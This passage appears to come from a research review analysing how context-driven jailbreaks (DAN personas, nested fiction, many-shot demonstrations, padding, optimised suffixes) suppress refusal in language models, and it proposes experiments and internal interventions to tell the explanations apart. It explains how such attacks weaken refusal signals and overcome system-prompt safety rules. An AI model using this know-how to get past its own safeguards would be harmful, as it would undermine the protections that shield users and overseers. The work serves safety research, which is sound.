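Differences between the models explain only part of the disagreement. Ministral had little safety training, and four of the models in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* were also easy to jailbreak, so jailbreaks may have more in common when refusal is already weak. But the results also differ on Llama 3.2 3B, which both studies tested. Subtracting jailbreak vectors lowered the success rate in that model from 100 to 14 percent on average, compared with 57 percent for a random vector. The probes, however, were right only 55 to 64 percent of the time on new attacks.

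The attacks don't explain it either, since both studies took many of theirs from the same earlier collection.

The tests differ more. A jailbreak vector compares an attack with the plain request, so it captures whatever the attack changes. The probes had to distinguish successful from unsuccessful attempts, all of which contained an attack. They also needed a threshold that still worked for attacks that weren't in their training data. Suppose a probe predicts success when the refusal signal is below 4, and a new attack lowers the signal to 1 when it succeeds and to 3 when it fails. The probe will predict success every time. If one attempt in five succeeds, it will be right 20 percent of the time, even though a threshold of 2 would separate the successes from the failures perfectly. Low accuracy on new attacks therefore doesn't rule out a shared signal.

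Jailbreak vectors could also transfer between attacks that work in different ways. Suppose one attack changes the model's state by (−6, 5, 0) and another by (−6, 0, 5), where the first number is the change in the refusal signal and the other two are effects specific to each attack. The cosine similarity is about 0.59, within the range the researchers found. Subtracting the first vector during the second attack gives (0, −5, 5), which returns the refusal signal to normal but leaves the second attack's specific effect in place.

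The word "mechanism" can refer to the last step, in which the refusal signal drops, or to everything that leads up to it. The transfer of jailbreak vectors is good evidence that attacks share the last step. The probes and the different patterns in *HARC* are moderate evidence that attacks reach it in different ways. Overriding, induction and distraction are explanations of how attacks reach that step, so a shared last step doesn't support any one of them over the others.

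One result from Kirch and colleagues also suggests some overlap, because a probe trained on jailbreaks could also change how models responded to plain harmful requests. They trained the probe on all the attacks and used it to edit the models' internal states while the models read these requests. Pushing the states towards jailbreak success raised compliance from 21.0 to 41.0 percent, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 4.8 percent.

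### Which of these attacks are context-driven?

Many of these attacks change the request instead of adding text around it, so they fall outside the definition of a context-driven jailbreak.

| Attack | What it changes | Context-driven? |
|---|---|---|
| DAN and other personas | Adds a character and its rules | Yes |
| DeepInception | Embeds the request in nested fiction | Yes |
| Few-shot and many-shot prompts | Add demonstrations | Yes |
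| Optimised suffixes | Add tokens that an automatic search has found | Yes, though the text means little |
| PAIR and persuasive rewrites | Reword the request | Mostly no |
| CodeAttack | Recasts the request as code | No |

Of the three attacks in *HARC*, only DAN relies on context, and it left the harm signal strong in Llama. The other two weakened the harm signal in the prompt, but both altered the request, so they are poor evidence that surrounding text can hide the harm in a request whose wording stays the same.

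There is less evidence about demonstrations. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* includes one jailbreak with a few examples, which succeeded on 86 to 99 percent of requests in the four models easiest to jailbreak. Subtracting its vector lowered the average success rate of all jailbreak types to between 0 and 7 percent, so its examples seem to lower the same refusal signal as jailbreaks without examples. This doesn't show whether the examples taught the model a task or simply weakened refusal, because the vector would transfer in either case. The researchers also warn that attacks with many examples may work quite differently, and none of these studies measured harm and refusal separately in such prompts.

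## Which experiments could separate the three explanations?

Most experiments on context-driven jailbreaks change several things at once. Adding demonstrations also makes the prompt longer, and Kim and colleagues mostly tested filler text together with a role instruction. Researchers could learn more by varying the content of the context, its length and the safety rule separately, while keeping the requests and the model the same. This could show whether distraction contributes to a jailbreak. Overriding and induction would be much harder to separate this way because they predict nearly the same behaviour, so researchers would also have to intervene inside the model.

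### A crossed design

One experiment could use several hundred harmful requests that the model refuses when asked alone. Each request would follow harmful compliance demonstrations, benign compliance demonstrations or meaningless text, at lengths of 1,000, 8,000 and 64,000 tokens. Every context would be tested both with no system prompt and with a system prompt that contains a safety rule. This gives 18 combinations, plus two conditions without any context. No condition would include a role instruction, and the request would always come last.

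| Comparison | What differs | What more compliance in the first condition suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Long against short meaningless text | Length | Distraction |
| Benign demonstrations against meaningless text of equal length | Examples of an assistant helping | Induction of a general habit of complying, overriding, or distraction by readable text |
| Harmful against benign demonstrations of equal length | Whether the answered requests were harmful | Induction or overriding |
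| Effect of a context without the safety rule against its effect with the rule | The rule | The rule protects against this context |

The first comparison best isolates distraction, although readable text could draw more attention than filler does. Benign demonstrations partly control for this difference, especially if they are rewrites of the harmful ones, as in one of Dai and Patel's conditions.

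The third comparison can't separate induction from overriding, because compliance would rise either way.

*LongGuard* includes a control that fills the context with copies of the unsafe passage instead of neutral text, which would be a useful extra condition. If a chat model refuses 500 copies of a harmful request but answers a single copy padded with filler to the same length, length alone can't be why it stopped refusing.

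The conclusion from the last comparison in the table can depend on whether changes in compliance are measured in percentage points or log-odds. Suppose a context raises compliance from 2 to 60 percent without the safety rule, and from 0.5 to 27 percent with it. The increase falls from 58 percentage points to 26.5, so the rule seems to have weakened the context's effect. But both increases are about 4.3 in log-odds, so the rule may have lowered the log-odds of compliance by the same amount with and without the context. A researcher should therefore report both scales.

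The experiment also needs enough requests to keep the margin of error small. If a model complies with half of 50 requests, the number Kim and colleagues used, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. With Dai and Patel's 1,404 requests, it is under 3 points. The margins are larger for the last comparison because it subtracts one difference from another.

### Which combinations researchers have tested

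| Context | No safety rule in the prompt | Safety rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful demonstrations | Anil and colleagues, up to nearly 70,000 tokens; Dai and Patel, up to 128 demonstrations | Kim and colleagues, with a safe instruction |
| Benign demonstrations | Dai and Patel, up to 128 demonstrations; Kim and colleagues, with a role instruction | Wang, Yang and colleagues, three examples plus a known jailbreak |
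| Filler text | Kim and colleagues, with a role instruction; Hadeliya and colleagues, with agents; *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, with web-page code | Padding plus a known jailbreak |

No study appears to cover all six combinations. The last cell comes from *Constitutional adapters* (2026), which compares system prompts with edits to a model's internal vectors as defences. The test added padding to requests that already used jailbreak templates. In short prompts, the system prompt protected the model about as well as steering it towards refusal. This protection weakened as the padding grew, until the model did worse with the system prompt than without it at the same length.

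If distraction means that the model attends less to the rule, it explains the first part of this decline, in which the rule's benefit shrinks towards zero. It doesn't explain why the model then becomes less safe than it would be with no rule, so distraction can't be the whole explanation. Because the prompts also contain jailbreak templates, we can't tell whether padding alone would weaken the rule.

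We can't simply combine cells from different studies, because the studies also differ in their models, requests and judges. The source of the demonstrations may matter too. Unlike Anil and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage in using examples from many harmful topics. They suggest this may be because they took their examples from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write theirs. A crossed experiment should therefore take all its harmful demonstrations from one source.

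Very long prompts can also degrade a model's performance. In preliminary runs by Hadeliya and colleagues, agents performed markedly worse from about 100,000 tokens of padding, and their performance then quickly approached zero. This is a reason to stop at 64,000 tokens and to include harmless requests in every condition to check that the model can still find and answer the last question.

### Three interventions inside the model

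The first intervention restores attention to the harmful request. A researcher records how much weight each relevant attention head puts on the request when it appears alone, then sets the same weight in the jailbreak prompt. The distraction explanation predicts that the model will refuse again if the request had lost attention in the jailbreak prompt.

The second intervention removes the task vector from a run with demonstrations, or transplants it into a run with only the plain request. Induction predicts that removing it restores refusal and that transplanting it causes compliance. To do this, the researcher first has to find the attention heads that carry the task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, describe a method from Todd and colleagues. It starts from a prompt whose examples have shuffled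 answers, so that they no longer show the task. It then replaces the output of one head $a$ with $\bar a$, that head's average output on intact prompts, and measures

$$\text{effect}(a) = P(\text{correct answer} \mid a := \bar a) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

If the replacement raises the probability of the correct answer with the shuffled examples from 0.05 to 0.20, the head's effect is 0.15. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

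This method needs changes before anyone can use it on jailbreaks. Harmful questions with shuffled answers still show an assistant that never refuses, so the baseline would contain much of the task. The "correct answer" would be the opening of a compliant reply, which a head that only suppresses refusal would also make more likely. Benign rewrites would be a better baseline. The researcher could then remove the resulting vector's component along the refusal direction. If the rest still made the model comply with plain requests, that would be fairly good evidence for induction, though the rest might still suppress refusal along other directions.

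The third intervention restores the refusal signal by adding the refusal direction back at the end of the prompt. This will usually make the model refuse, whatever caused the jailbreak.

### Why restoring the refusal signal decides nothing

Restoring a model's refusal signal does not separate the three explanations, because it acts after the step on which they disagree. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is above 5, and a plain harmful request produces a signal of 8. The signal might fall to 2 because a long context draws attention away from the harm, because a competing push to comply lowers it, or because the model inferred a task from examples. In all three cases, adding 6 returns the signal to 8 and the model refuses.

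Removing the refusal signal also doesn't show how a particular context makes a model lose it. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), ablating the refusal direction raised attack success in three open models from 2–8 percent to 77–100 percent without any jailbreak context.

In *Constitutional adapters*, steering towards refusal at every token kept working as the padding grew, while the system prompt failed. This defence may be useful in practice, but its success isn't evidence that padding works by distraction, because the steering would also have countered an override.

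Restoring the refusal signal is still a useful check on the method. If the model complies even with the signal restored to its normal strength, the jailbreak must bypass the part of refusal that the researcher measured. This could happen with PAIR, since the refusal signal stayed active during that attack in *HARC*. Other attacks in that study affected the signals differently, so a researcher would have to run the interventions separately for each kind of jailbreak.

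Intervening on the harm signal might reveal more, since it acts earlier. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) ablated a harm direction in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, and the refusal rate on harmful prompts dropped from about 94 to about 60 percent. The direction therefore influences refusal, but the models still refused most harmful prompts without it. The test used only the first 50 tokens of each reply.

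### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher runs the first two interventions on the same jailbreak prompts, separately and together. These numbers are invented:

| Condition | Compliance | Share of the context's effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 2% | |
| Context | 60% | 0% |
| Context, attention restored | 50% | 17% |
| Context, task vector removed | 15% | 78% |
| Context, both | 10% | 86% |

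The context raises compliance by 58 percentage points. If an intervention leaves compliance at $c$ percent, the share of this effect that it removes is

$$\frac{60 - c}{60 - 2}$$

Restoring attention eliminates 10 of the 58 points (17 percent), and removing the task vector eliminates 45 (78 percent). Doing both eliminates 50 (86 percent), less than the 95 percent expected if the two effects simply added together.

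The shares can't be added together because both interventions can stop some of the same jailbreaks. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, restoring attention prevents 10 harmful answers and removing the task vector prevents 45. If 5 requests are in both groups, the two interventions together prevent 50 harmful answers, but adding the separate shares gives 55 because it counts those 5 requests twice.

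The mismatch can be much larger. If a jailbreak needs both distraction and an inferred task, repairing either one removes 100 percent of the effect, so the shares add up to 200 percent. If either cause is enough by itself, repairing only one removes 0 percent, but repairing both removes the whole effect. A researcher who ran only one intervention in the second case would wrongly conclude that the step it repaired didn't matter.

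Wang, Wang and colleagues faced the same problem when they divided an improvement in function vectors between two parts of attention. They used a Shapley value, which here averages a factor's effect when it is added first and when it is added second. In the invented example, restoring attention lowers compliance by 10 points when done first and by 5 when done after removing the task vector, an average of 7.5. Removing the task vector lowers compliance by 45 points when done first and by 40 when done second, an average of 42.5. The averages add up to the full 50 points. This divides the total fairly but doesn't show the overlap, so the researcher should also report all four results.

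Whether the two effects overlap depends partly on the scale. In log-odds, restoring attention lowers compliance by 0.41 and removing the task vector lowers it by 2.14, for a sum of 2.55. Doing both lowers it by 2.60, so the effects are nearly independent on this scale. Doing both also removes only about 61 percent of the context's effect in log-odds, compared with 86 percent in percentage points.

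The remaining 8 points aren't evidence for overriding, because they could equally come from a part of the task vector that the researcher failed to remove. The 17 percent attributed to attention distraction is also uncertain, because restoring attention to the request may have weakened the demonstrations.

### Attention interventions also change what the model learns

An attention head's weights sum to 1, so raising the request's share from 20 to 60 percent can cut the demonstrations' share from 80 to 40 percent.

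One way to avoid this is to add the missing information directly to the head's output $o$ and leave all the other weights unchanged:

$$o' = o + \sum_{j \in \text{request}} (A^0_j - A_j)\, v_j$$

Here $A^0_j$ and $A_j$ are the weights on token $j$ in the plain prompt and the jailbreak prompt, and $v_j$ is the information the head collects from that token. The demonstrations keep their full contribution. But if this edit raises the request's total weight from 0.2 to 0.9, all the weights together add up to 1.7, which never happens in an unedited model.

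A prompt that contains both demonstrations and filler would allow a more natural edit. Suppose a head gives 20 percent of its attention to the request, 40 percent to the demonstrations and 40 percent to the filler. Moving the filler's share to the request raises the request to 60 percent and leaves the demonstrations at 40 percent, without changing the total. Later layers could still process the demonstrations differently, but the edit would avoid the most direct confound, which is taking attention away from the demonstrations to give it to the request.

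Attention and task learning overlap because models build function vectors by attending to examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues studied this process with a two-by-two experiment in which they separately changed which positions the attention heads attended to and what information the heads took from them.

A similar experiment could compare two jailbreak contexts, one with harmful demonstrations and one with benign rewrites that have the same number of tokens. The researcher would pair each run's attention weights with the information from each run. If the model complied whenever the information came from the harmful demonstrations, even with the benign run's weights, a shift in attention couldn't explain the difference between the two contexts. Both contexts might draw some attention away from the request, so the experiment would also need a run with the request alone for comparison.

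### Has anyone combined two interventions?

No study published by October 2026 appears to have both restored attention and removed a task vector on the same jailbreak prompts. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) came closest in an appendix to *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, where they compared weak and strong changes to the same attention heads.

One experiment tested the hypothesis that jailbreak frames work by drawing attention to themselves. It put 200 harmful requests into four jailbreak frames and two harmless ones, and kept only the requests that each model refused without a frame, which left 198 for Qwen2.5-7B, 130 for Llama-3.1-8B and 32 for Mistral-7B. The jailbreak frames redirected attention from the request to the frame, but they did so just as much when the model refused as when it complied.

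The attention shift didn't predict the outcome, which is evidence against the simplest version of distraction. However, the main measure was how much the request's tokens attended to the frame, not how much the end of the prompt attended to the request. As in other studies, averaging over many heads could also hide changes in the few that affect the outcome.

Gautam and colleagues then intervened on selected heads. Adjusting the heads' attention scores, or making their output weaker or stronger, had small and inconsistent effects on compliance. Entirely removing the top heads' output reduced compliance much more and left behaviour on harmless prompts close to normal. So these heads help cause the jailbreak, but a modest change in attention doesn't undo it. Removing a head's output eliminates both its attention pattern and the information it carries, so we can't tell from the stronger result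 which of these mattered.

One training method is meant to keep attention stable by teaching a model to use the same attention weights for the shared text with and without a frame. On one set of harmful requests, this lowered average attack success across five models from 35 to 27 percent. Success fell from 51 to 23 percent in Gemma-3-4B but rose from 6 to 27 percent in Qwen3-4B.

Training attention also affects more than attention. In experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken suggestion, Gautam and colleagues compared attention training with methods that trained the residual stream or the MLPs. All three changed the output of a middle attention layer in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.75. A model that becomes safer after attention training may therefore have changed in much the same way as one trained on its internal vectors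 directly.

### Edited models may behave in unusual ways

An intervention can restore refusal by putting the model into a state that no ordinary prompt produces. Yin and colleagues had to choose the size of their edits with this in mind, because smaller edits had little effect and larger ones made the model's output unstable. If a result appears only within a narrow range of edit strengths, it may reflect the edit more than how the jailbreak works.

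*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test. It collects 400 cases, 50 for each of eight open models, in which the model gave an actionable harmful answer. For each case, it adds 19 variants of the harmful request and 10 harmless prompts with a similar structure or the same alarming words. A precise repair should make the model refuse the variants and answer the harmless prompts.

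The four steering methods tested were described as activation patching, although they add or scale vectors rather than copy them from another run. Some methods that made models refuse the harmful variants also made them refuse many of the harmless neighbours. This could happen even when scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so those scores would not have revealed the extra refusals.

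*PatchBench* measures this collateral damage but doesn't test whether the edited internal states are unnatural. A highly unusual state could still produce the right answers to all 30 prompts. But the test would detect an attention intervention that simply makes a model more likely to refuse, and researchers could easily add it to the design above. They could also compare each edited vector with the range of vectors from ordinary prompts, and include random edits of the same size.

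Task vectors have their own difficulty, which is that they can work even when they can't be translated into meaningful words. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested function vectors on 12 simple tasks in six versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, and also used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate vectors into words as if they came from its last layer. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the function vector worked although the logit lens found no sign of the right answer at any layer. Even vectors that worked more than 90 percent of the time translated into incoherent lists of words.

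A researcher therefore can't translate a vector into words to confirm that it represents "answer harmful requests", and has to judge it by its effects. How well a transplant works also depends on the task. Function vectors produced correct plurals 85 to 100 percent of the time, but reversed a sentence's sentiment only 5 to 20 percent of the time.

### Other components can compensate

If removing a component has no effect, the component may be irrelevant, or another one may have taken over. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) zeroed the three internal features that each of four successful attacks activated most strongly. The model still produced harmful content in all four cases. The features may have been side effects of the attacks, or the attacks may have had other routes to the same result. The paper recommends selecting features by their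 measured effect, or intervening on whole pathways.

A model can have several mechanisms for refusing. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to refuse through multiple directions, so that losing one would not disable refusal. In Llama3-8B, prompt jailbreaks weakened the first five directions by 10 to 58 percent. An experiment that restored only one of these directions might therefore fail to restore refusal, even if the weakening of that direction was part of the cause.

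Removing a task vector gives clearer evidence when it restores refusal than when it doesn't. If refusal returns, and removing a random vector of the same size doesn't restore it, the task vector probably helped suppress refusal. If refusal doesn't return, the researcher should remove larger groups of components before concluding that the model hadn't inferred a task.

### Closed models and differences between models

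Outside researchers can run the crossed design on closed frontier models, but only the developers can run the internal interventions, because these require access to the weights.

Even among open models, results from one may not hold for another. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) argues that even models trained in the same way can differ in which jailbreaks work on them. In all twelve models, however, ablating the model's own refusal direction doubled its vulnerability to plain harmful requests, so the last step towards refusal seems more consistent across models than the ways of disrupting it. An experiment to separate overriding, induction and distraction would need several models, preferably including some that differ only in their random starting point.

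### Do instructions and examples create the same task?

A model can learn its task from an instruction, as in many role-play jailbreaks, or from examples, as in many-shot prompts. If the model stored both kinds of task in the same internal form, a safety rule and a set of harmful demonstrations would compete to set the same task vector. It would then be hard to tell whether the demonstrations had overridden the rule or taught the model a new task.

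Davidson and colleagues tested this with about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They extracted one function vector from examples and another from written instructions. To get the instruction vector, they compared prompts that stated the task with three kinds of uninformative text: random token sequences, ordinary prose and instructions for other tasks. In the best models, adding this vector raised accuracy from below 20 percent to above 50 percent on questions without instructions or examples.

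The two vectors came mostly from different attention heads. Their 20 most important heads included seven in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Even four is far more than expected by chance, since two random sets of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 on average.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, which suggests they carry different information. But for some models and tests, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from stronger steering.

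The overlap was also uneven, because heads found with instructions were usually more useful for examples than heads found with examples were for instructions. Davidson and colleagues tested this with mixed vectors, which they built by taking the heads identified with one kind of prompt and recording their output on the other. The effects of instructions were also spread over more heads, which would make an instructed task harder to remove than a demonstrated one.

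Instructions also seem to depend more on later training than examples do. In the OLMo-2 models, function vectors from examples worked at every training stage, while those from instructions improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training. These kinds of training also teach models to refuse, so a safety rule in the system prompt may depend on mechanisms that a task demonstrated by examples only partly uses.

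If these findings hold for jailbreaks, a researcher could remove much of a task the model learned from harmful demonstrations while leaving its representation of a written safety rule mostly intact. That would help separate induction from overriding if what is overridden is a safety rule in the system prompt. It would help less if what is overridden is the model's trained tendency to refuse, which doesn't come from an instruction in the prompt. A vector extracted from demonstrations might also fail to capture the task in a role-play jailbreak, and then removing it would have no effect even if induction were the right explanation.

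Davidson and colleagues found no common representation, but they caution that their method may have missed one. They studied models with at most 8 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved a request the model would normally refuse. A direct test would compare a vector from demonstrations of harmful compliance with one from a written instruction to answer every request, and check whether removing either vector stops both kinds of jailbreak.
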